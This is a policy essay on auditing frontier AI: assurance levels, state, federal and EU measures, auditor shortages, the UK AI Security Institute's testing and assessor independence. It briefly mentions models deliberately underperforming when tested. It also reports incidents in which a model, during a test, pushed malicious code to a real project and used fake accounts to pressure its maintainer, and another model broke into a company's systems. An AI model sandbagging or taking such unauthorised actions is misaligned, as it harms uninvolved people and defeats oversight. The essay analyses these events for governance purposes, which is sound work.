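| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, including its written reasoning, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; some key staff | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
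| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of the main systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Months at least | $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the developer's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | All models and their weights, training data, safety discussions and records of computing use | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
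| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The developer is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the developer. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The tests can reveal a dangerous ability that standard methods bring out, or an obvious mismatch between the company's policies and its documents, but they can't reveal a second model that the company didn't mention.

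An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and staff who ignore the written policy. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one customers use, but still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

AAL-3 is meant to expose most concealment, partly through compute accounting, which tracks how a developer uses its chips. Suppose the chips could perform 100 units of work in a month, and the developer can show that it used 60 for training and 35 for serving customers. If the records are genuine, any secret training run that month used at most five units, and the auditor can work out how large a hidden model could be.

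AAL-4 drops that proviso. Several teams check the records and the hardware independently, and the developer's employees can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared chips. The authors took this level from arms control, and they think it may be necessary for verifying any future agreement between the United States and China to limit AI.

For now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they are unsure about both dates.

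### Where existing assessments fall on the scale

Most of the outside evaluations that AI companies already use fall short of Level 1 (AAL-1), although Fortune (2026) described them as similar to it. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and they report that most outside evaluators have only an ordinary user's access. Even evaluators with early access seldom get more than a few weeks, and often get only days. Some have found that the developer changed the model during the test, which made the earlier results useless.

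METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is among the first assessments that the paper places at AAL-1. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence. It also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether the published version's redactions were reasonable. The British and American government institutes have had deeper access than most private evaluators, and before release, developers fixed some of the problems the institutes found.

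An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't meet even AAL-1, because the certifier doesn't test models for dangerous abilities. But AAL-2 includes some of a management auditor's work, such as checking whether staff decisions follow written policy. Compliance skills therefore become more useful at higher levels, though they are never sufficient.

### Why compliance work would fall short

Brundage and colleagues argue only indirectly against relying on ordinary compliance work. They list accounting firms, law firms and penetration testers among the possible auditors, and they do not object to compliance firms as such.

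The best evidence for this view concerns security. Some leading developers already buy conventional security audits, such as SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls. The market for these audits is mature, but assessment of risks specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights or attacks on the model itself, remains far less developed. Developers' demand for compliance work has not produced the specialised assessors they need. The evidence isn't conclusive, because frontier AI is young and few developers have asked for more than compliance audits.

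Proponents of this view also fear that audits will become box-ticking. Once a measure becomes a target, companies improve their scores and neglect what the measure was meant to track. This happens in any compliance scheme, but slow-moving standards make it worse for frontier AI. A bank can tolerate a slightly outdated checklist, but a frontier auditor using last year's checklist may not test for abilities that models have gained since.

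Deception is even harder for an ordinary auditor to deal with. Financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, although accountants have had far longer than AI auditors to develop their methods. A frontier auditor may also have to deal with a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test, and checking whether staff kept proper records is little help with that.

These arguments show that frontier audits need skills and access that compliance work doesn't supply, but not that frontier auditors must work in separate firms. The proposal is for large professional firms to work with small specialist ones, either in a consortium or with one as the other's subcontractor. The separate institutions it proposes would set standards for frontier auditors and hold them to account.

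### What the plan asks of governments

The most important of these would be an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit created in the reforms after Enron to oversee the auditors of American listed companies. The AI version would inspect audits, withdraw credentials from bad auditors, and write standards that a government would approve. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep those industries from controlling it.

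They also want governments to require frontier audits when they buy AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence, and to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If businesses know which risks they bear themselves, they have more reason to prefer audited models. They would also have governments give auditors who follow good practice some protection from lawsuits. A small auditor could go bankrupt if a developer sued over a finding that reduced its share price, so it might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, where an audit is most useful.

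The main request for public money is for research, which philanthropists and developers would also help fund. The research would develop ways to test a large model without exposing its secrets, prove how a company used its chips, and detect changes to a model after an audit. Researchers have already tested a model confidentially, but only a small one that was not in commercial use.

The plan would fund tools that only frontier auditors need and use rules and purchasing to give those auditors clients, whereas Britain has spent mostly on measurement and on organising a profession for everyday assurance, and hopes that this will attract customers.

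### Which laws and agreements now call for frontier audits

By December 2026 several governments had begun to create such clients, or to decide who could serve them. The table's entries for the American states come from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones. The entries for the federal bill come from the July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

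| Measure | Who must undergo assessment | By whom | When | Who qualifies the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | An independent third party | Every year | No licensing scheme reported |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody as yet | Auditors on a state register | Once standards and the register exist | The state |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Nobody as yet | Licensed organisations, if a later law creates them | A licensing bill could come in early 2027 | An existing or new state agency |
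| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Independent outside assessors, if the signatory can find qualified ones | The underlying duties have applied since August 2025 | The developer, under the code's terms |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A third party with experience of frontier safety | From one year after enactment, then every year | The developer, under the bill's terms |
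| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A licensed independent verification organisation | After licensing rules, due within 180 days of enactment | The Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | An external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Nobody |

Illinois is the only one of the three states whose law creates demand for auditors. The law also requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and it sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing audit results.

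California is working on the supply of AI auditors. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to verify AI systems or developers. AB 1405 bars anyone not on the state's register from offering or conducting an AI audit. As the Transparency Coalition describes it, the ban is not limited to audits of frontier models, so a firm that audits recruitment programs would also have to register. A register that covers both kinds of auditor will be of limited use to a frontier developer unless it shows which ones can do frontier work.

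Virginia has only commissioned a study. Its Joint Commission on Technology and Science is to recommend how the state should license these organisations.

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, and those who comply with it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluation, including after the model is on the market, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Fortune reported that some people read the Act and the code together as implying a need for independent auditors. The code supports that reading better than the Act does, because the Act lets the developers of most high-risk systems assess themselves.

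The exception that lets developers skip an assessment when too few assessors are qualified makes sense, but it could prolong the shortage. When developers skip assessments, new firms have fewer customers to justify hiring staff. Public money for training frontier assessors would be unusually valuable because each new qualified firm would make the exception harder to use.

**Federal bills.** The July version of the FRONTIER Act separates two tasks that other proposals tend to combine. The first is an annual compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. A conventional audit firm could lead this audit if it employed or contracted people with expertise in frontier safety. The second is a licensed assessment of whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate, which requires judging the danger itself.

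To get a licence under the bill, an applicant would have to submit its tests, methods and staff qualifications, show how it would keep up with technology, and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. The Commerce Department would revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. It would also revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This would put more of the risk of a wrong verdict on the assessor than most compliance schemes do.

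Both duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. Brundage and colleagues point out that the computing power a model uses while answering, which the bill doesn't count, has become more important. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less training, some developers could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

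None of this is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and that two rival proposals rely more directly on government. One would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the other would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### The White House accord

The accord has the earliest deadline and the vaguest terms. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it is meant to be "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. *Trump's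 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical and summarizes part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Each is also to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. There is no stated deadline for finishing the audits. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check.

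The White House published these commitments on 3 December, four weeks before the hiring deadline. ControlCase needed more than 16 months to gain accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which is far more settled than frontier auditing. No new scheme could vet frontier auditors in four weeks, so the companies will have to hire from the existing pool of auditors.

Audit firms have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

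She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and has certified Anthropic, one of the signatories, against ISO/IEC 42001. Rules that favoured accredited firms would help her company win this work. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar request, partly because rules would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful auditors. Both firms have a commercial interest, but the gap they describe is real. Buyers of everyday assurance already struggle to recognise a thorough audit, and a developer may not want one.

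An easy partial remedy would be for the accord to require each auditor to state the assurance level of its audit, so the public could see whether a company had bought three weeks of tests or a year-long investigation.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that frontier assessment had only a few hundred full-time staff in January 2026, many of them in government. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. These organisations would have to serve the six signatories of the accord, the developers covered by the Illinois law and the signatories of the EU code, though many of these are the same companies.

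Money is a smaller obstacle. By the paper's estimates, one AAL-1 audit for each of the six signatories would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total. Companies of their size can easily afford that, but money can't produce experienced staff by the end of December.

The authors accept that nobody could soon audit every frontier developer at the highest levels. They think broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable if auditors recruit from universities and other professions. They want regular public reports on how many audits the field can do well, and they warn that demanding more than that encourages auditors to cut corners. Governments could avoid overloading auditors by starting with AAL-1, the lowest level, and raising the requirement as the number of auditors grows, though a dangerous model might be developed before there are enough auditors.

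If Illinois, the EU and the White House accepted the same audit report, a developer wouldn't need three teams to examine the same model. None of the measures guarantees this, and an EU assessor is unlikely to accept a report that omits risks the code covers. Common rules for access and reporting would let the existing staff audit more models at almost no cost.

### No settled standard

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an account of AVERI's launch, states that no standards exist for auditing the safety and security of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem, and finds little agreement even on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

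The field lacks two kinds of standard. The first is for how to conduct an audit, and there has been some progress on it. In December 2025 a group of evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published an initial standard, AEF-1, covering matters such as the assessor's access, independence and freedom to publish.

The second concerns how safe a developer has to be, and much less exists here. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain, so an auditor can confirm that a company fully followed a weak policy. They propose auditing against industry practice as well, which helps if one company is careless but not if the whole industry is.

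The July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to avoid the problem by letting each licensed organisation propose its own method for assessing whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This keeps outdated methods out of the statute, but it leaves private assessors to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Two competent organisations could disagree about the same evidence, and developers would have a strong incentive to hire the more lenient one unless the government chose for them.

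Auditors learn which methods work by doing audits, so waiting for a settled standard would slow that learning. A report at AAL-1 can be useful without any agreed threshold for risk if the auditor states exactly what they tested and found. Such a report can't certify that a model is safe, and a law that treated it as a certificate would mislead the public.

### A closed circle of specialists

The people who know enough to write rules for frontier audits are often the people who would conduct the audits. METR, Transluce and AVERI are founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Their staff also helped write the January paper, which recommends the forum's standard and proposes that "the AI evaluation ecosystem" set up an accreditation programme. All eight founding members are in the United States or Britain. If these groups defined competence as the work they already do, newcomers would struggle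 to qualify. The groups also depend on the same few developers for access, so a mistaken assumption could spread through the whole field without anyone outside noticing.

This arrangement is hard to avoid at first, since outsiders can't write competent tests for bioweapons risk. The British government solved a similar problem in penetration testing by setting the standard itself and later accepting qualifications from an industry body. The proposed oversight board would work similarly if its outside members had enough expertise to disagree with the specialists.

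Joint teams could also widen the circle of people involved in frontier auditing. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand models, that assurance professionals understand governance and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company, already offer a SOC 2 examination together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is everyday assurance, and two of AIUC's staff co-wrote the January paper, so it widens the circle only slightly. But a joint frontier team would give accountants practice in the harder work of frontier auditing.

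Ordinary clients, such as banks and supermarkets, could also make frontier auditors less dependent on developers. In financial auditing, a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees is a common warning sign. For a specialist with $5 million in annual fees, a single $1 million audit of a developer would be 20%. If the specialist earned another $5 million from ordinary clients, the same audit would be 10%. Brundage and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and it may be their paper's best argument for keeping frontier auditors connected to the wider assurance market.

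## The view that frontier testing belongs in public laboratories

Governments can also test frontier models themselves. Britain does this through AISI and the United States through CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Some supporters of a private market want such bodies to keep part of the work. Thurnherr and colleagues hope that governments will eventually oversee a market that pays for itself but would leave the most sensitive tests to public laboratories.

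### Why a state might do its own testing

A tester has to know what useful instructions for an advanced biological weapon look like to judge whether a model gives them, and governments classify some of that knowledge. Private staff can sometimes get security clearance, but Thurnherr and colleagues think large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most secret material. They also warn against exaggerating the problem, because many tests of biological risk need no classified information.

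| Question | What the test's designer needs | Who should design it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon? | Possibly classified data, and deep access to the model | A public laboratory |
| Does the model help people make progress towards such a weapon using unclassified information? | Biologists, but little special access | Several outside groups with public money, and perhaps developers |
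| Can someone with ordinary access get the model to help with a cyber attack? | Security specialists and mostly unclassified information | Several outside groups with public money, and perhaps developers |

By these criteria a public laboratory is essential for some tests and unnecessary for many others.

Secrecy may also keep the public from ever learning the rules or the results. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who argues that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

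Developers may find it easier to trust a government laboratory with an unreleased model, because it has no other clients, whereas a private assessor might soon work for a competitor. This advantage is limited, since developers have also given unreleased models to METR and other private assessors.

Test results may have to reach the security services quickly. If a model can break into well-defended networks, the people who defend those networks need to know. A public laboratory can tell them directly, whereas a private assessor may have signed a confidentiality agreement that requires it to get the developer's consent first.

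There may also be too few customers for a firm to recover the cost of spending months building a difficult test, since only a handful of companies build frontier models.

### What AISI and CAISI do

AISI tests models before release, usually for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards, and publishes some of the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. It also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 2025 it found them six to ten months behind the frontier. A later test of their cyber skills showed a narrower gap.

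The British government gave AISI's predecessor £100 million in 2023. AISI reports that by late 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor.

CAISI evaluates models before and after release and does related research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and confirmed that those with Anthropic and OpenAI continue. But CAISI is not the only American reviewer. Under the voluntary framework that companies accepted in August 2026, a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reports that officials from several agencies will run the review, that the National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify,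 and that the benchmarks for that decision may be classified.

These laboratories depend on politicians rather than on fees from developers. Axios reported that the Trump administration renamed CAISI and was expected to shift its focus from safety to faster AI development. One director reportedly lost the job after four days. CAISI kept testing models throughout, but a private assessor with many clients would be harder for one government to redirect.

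### £120 million and £11 million

In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for AISI, almost 11 times the size of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The Treasury's list of measures doesn't give the period the £120 million covers, so the annual difference could be larger or smaller.

AISI has to pay scientists and buy computing power, while the fund was supposed to help firms start work that customers would later pay for. Even so, judging by its spending, Britain relies on a public laboratory for frontier work far more than its roadmap for the assurance market suggests. If AISI spent a tenth of the new money, £12 million, on contracts with private assessors, that would be more than the whole fund. At the January estimates by Brundage and colleagues, it would pay for roughly 25 to 50 frontier audits at the lowest assurance level.

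### What AISI found in the Zero Energy test

AISI's report of December 2026 is a good example of what a public laboratory can establish. It describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI concluded then that the model could attack networks of that kind, but noted that the range lacked many real-world defences.

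AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that this network has stronger security and that nobody planted a way in. A model has to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

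| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Narayan, the AI minister, said officials had not expected a model to succeed until 2027 (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI, acting as an outside checker, judged that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

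The test conditions limit what the results show about attacks on real companies. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same help. The network also had no security team to respond to the attack, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. That is reasonable for what the models could do in these conditions, but the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

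Private firms could have done part of this work. AISI built the range with one, the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Irregular, a private assessor, separately compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and also found a sharp increase. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 27% to 59% in the success rate on one set of simulated attacks. On a set that uses real software and hardware, success on the easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category. AISI's advantages were the NCSC's help with the design and a direct route to the people responsible for national cyber defence, who promptly told organisations to reassess their resilience.

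The costs support the argument about customers. If the 23 successful runs cost about the median amounts, AISI used less than $7,000 worth of the two models. Designing, building and securing the range took five months. Nearly all the expense comes before the first test, and the range lost much of its value as a measure of progress once models could solve it every time. A private firm would have to charge its few clients enough to replace such a test every year or so, while a public laboratory could pay for the replacement from its budget.

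### The 17 days without new models

AISI can't do this work without access to unreleased models, and it has no legal power to demand that access. Developers have shared these models voluntarily since 2023. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model in early September 2026, the first time the institute had been left out of tests before an Anthropic release. Anthropic offered the model only to some American organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access.

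On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and justified the policy by saying "they're American companies". The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the news the second blow to AISI that month.

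The White House withdrew the request on or before 11 October, when the Telegraph reported the change. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as allowing developers to share models, not instructing them to. The usual figure of 17 days for the disruption runs from the first report of the request to the report of its withdrawal. Counting from the news about Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, the disruption lasted at least 32 days. Access did return in practice, and AISI had an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

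Legislation would protect AISI's access to models better against a reluctant developer than against a foreign government. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. But if the US government told an American company not to submit a model, the company might delay the model's British release.

### Whether private assessors would keep access

A private British assessor would probably be more vulnerable than AISI to losing access to models. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that, earlier in 2026, the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a rule applies to a British firm's employees as well as to British officials, and it could also exclude foreign staff at an American firm. AISI belongs to a government that can raise the matter with the White House. Its staff also still get paid when it loses access,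 while a firm that charges for each test loses income.

American assessors would have been safer in September, because the request concerned a foreign institute, but they still depend on Washington for access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports, citing CNBC's sources, that the administration controls which organisations may use frontier models through Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes. The White House calls participation voluntary. If it can veto access for a bank or a software company, it can presumably do the same to an assessor.

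Private assessors can also lose access because a developer disliked their last report. This can happen to AISI too, but excluding a government institute attracts more attention than not renewing a small firm's contract. The best protection is to have capable assessors in several countries, some public and some private, so that no single decision excludes them all. In September Britain had no obvious substitute for AISI.

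### Two tests that affected real systems

Both kinds of assessor made serious mistakes in 2026. Irregular was running a cyber security test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 when a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Nolan, citing The Information, reports that the model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular said this was the same kind of configuration error as in incidents Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had not escaped from a secure environment.

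In AISI's July incident, models took unsanctioned actions against people who had nothing to do with the test (AISI, 2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI found such actions in ten of the 122 runs it reviewed.

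Irregular's model got online by accident, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI's cyber tests normally allowed this at the time but no longer do. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible. AISI's larger budget and close links to the security services therefore did not prevent a basic failure of containment.

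Two incidents can't show which kind of assessor is safer, particularly when we don't know how many tests each ran. AISI did explain itself quickly, publishing a report on 4 August after noticing the problem on 28 July. It then published a study of the models' behaviour in October. Any assessor could do the same, but a private one may need its client's permission to publish, so governments could make prompt disclosure a condition of accreditation or public contracts.

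Developers seem to have continued to trust AISI after the incident. One of OpenAI's models was involved, but the company still gave the institute an unreleased model in November. Anthropic published its own analysis alongside AISI's.

### Whether public testing crowds out private firms

If AISI tests models for free, developers have less reason to pay anyone else. A developer releasing a model can describe AISI's work and claim the model was independently checked. The developer's engineers also have limited time to help outside testers, and they are likely to put a government institute first. Thurnherr and colleagues say one disadvantage of in-house government work is that it fails to encourage other evaluators.

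Public laboratories also hire from the same small pool as private assessors, and the extra £120 million will let AISI hire more people. It pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but it attracts people with other benefits, such as a public mission and access to unreleased models.

Defenders of public testing can reply that much of this work would not otherwise happen, so public funding for it doesn't displace private spending. No developer has an obvious reason to pay for five months' work on a test that might show its product to be dangerous and let the assessor publish the result. AISI also reduces other assessors' costs by giving away its software, and people who leave the institute take their skills to private employers.

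Events so far fit the reply better. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all operated independently since 2023, the year the government set up AISI, and both Irregular and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra. But nobody has measured how large private assessors would have grown without free public testing, so crowding out may still have slowed their growth.

The risk that AISI will take customers from private firms depends mostly on which tests it runs. It will take far fewer if it concentrates on classified biology, new kinds of test, and checks of other assessors' work than if it repeats routine attacks on chatbots that a dozen firms could carry out.

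### Ways to combine public and private work

Contracts are the most direct way for AISI to build private capacity. A firm that helps AISI design a difficult test gets paid and learns skills that compliance work doesn't teach. Government staff can supervise the firm and supply secret information when needed. SpecterOps' work on Zero Energy shows that this is practical. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that coordination makes joint work expensive, and a firm with only one government customer is vulnerable if that customer changes its plans.

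Grants give outsiders more freedom, but AISI's have not gone to ordinary assurance firms. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government announced £5 million in March 2025 for researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, enough for 25 projects at the maximum of £200,000 each. Such grants can produce new methods, but companies can't use the money to hire testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to become a research funder, because this would take up its technical staff's time. Another public body could handle the applications and ask AISI to judge only the most promising ones.

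**Secure facilities** would give private assessors access to AISI's advantages. Each private assessor now has to persuade every developer that the assessor's computers are secure. AISI could instead run a closed testing environment to which developers send a model once. Approved assessors would work there under supervision and leave with their results but not the model. Since the July incident, AISI has improved its containment and monitoring, which small firms would struggle to match. The enclaves AISI piloted with Anthropic and OpenMined could provide some of the technology.

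A shared facility would concentrate risk, because one configuration error could affect every assessor who used it. It would also depend on the same permission from Washington as AISI's own tests. Assessors who relied on it entirely would have lost access in September when AISI did, so assessors would need to keep their own agreements with developers where they could.

AISI could negotiate those agreements too. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies arrange access on behalf of outside assessors, which would let officials see whether the contracts cover the right risks. They also suggest that governments temporarily accept liability for new assessors. After the Irregular incident, this would appeal to a small firm that fears a ruinous claim. But it would weaken the firm's incentive to be careful unless the government required strict containment rules in return.

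AISI's used tests could help identify competent frontier assessors for accreditation. The Zero Energy range no longer separates the best models from one another, but AISI knows that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve it and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An applicant could test both models on the range without knowing which was which. If it reported that neither could break in, its methods would have missed a serious danger. UKAS could use the results when deciding whether to accredit the applicant as a testing laboratory, so AISI would not have to judge its own competitors.

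OpenAI would have to let applicants use its models with the safeguards off, inside a secure facility. AISI would also have to keep the details of the range secret and replace the range regularly, or applicants would learn the answer in advance. But the government would reuse a test it has already paid for, and assessors would have to show that they can find a dangerous ability, not just describe how they would look for one.

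## Whether assessors paid by developers can be independent

An assessor that passes a test on one of AISI's old ranges has shown that it can find a dangerous ability. It is less certain to report one when the developer chose the assessor, pays its fee and can hire a competitor next time. More assessors will soon be in that position. Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

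Sceptics argue that developers with this much power over the assessors they pay will tend to get the answers they want, and that governments funding the industry's growth are paying for false confidence.

### How a client gets a lenient report

The prospect of repeat business can compromise an assessor's independence even if no one pays a bribe. Suppose a firm charges a developer $500,000 to test a new model and expects to test the next three at the same price. If a harsh report halves the chance of each later contract, it costs the firm $750,000 in expected fees, more than the firm earned for writing it. The firm can protect that income without lying. It can accept a narrow scope, stop after two weeks instead of four, or report that it found no evidence of a danger it barely looked for. This is hard to detect in frontier testing, because readers can't easily tell whether a good result came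 from a safe model or a weak test.

Even if every assessor is honest, some are stricter than others. Developers learn which firms are lenient and hire them more often, so those firms grow. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing that found a systematic bias towards the results managers wanted. It also notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

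A lenient report harms the people who believe it. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a strict assessor catches eight in ten of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. A model that passes this assessor has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, while a model that passes an assessor who passes everything still has a 10% chance. A reader who mistakes the lenient assessor for the strict one will therefore underestimate the chance of danger by a factor of more than four, and might have been more careful with no report.

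The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Miranda Bogen, one of its authors, similarly describes "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence" in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*. After an accident, a developer could point to its audit as proof that it had been careful, and this defence would be more persuasive if the government had funded or accredited the auditor.

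The term "third party" is contested. The Ada Lovelace Institute reserves it for assessors who have no contract with the organisation they examine, for instance because a government appointed them. It calls an outside assessor with such a contract a second party, though it concedes that the line is often unclear in practice. Its definition of a second party covers ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, the auditors that the signatories of the White House accord are hiring, and most of the firms that Britain's roadmap calls third-party.

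After interviewing 15 professionals and experts, the institute also concluded that certifying assessors is "not a silver bullet", partly because it might not make practice consistent enough. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the institute uses Volkswagen's emissions scandal to show how a company's internal assurance can whitewash unethical conduct. The institute concludes that assurance needs enforcement behind it. A voluntary code of ethics, like the one Britain's consortium is drafting, doesn't provide that enforcement.

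The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes outside assessment as something firms use "where appropriate" to complement their internal work. This leaves the developer to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

### Ties that remain without a fee

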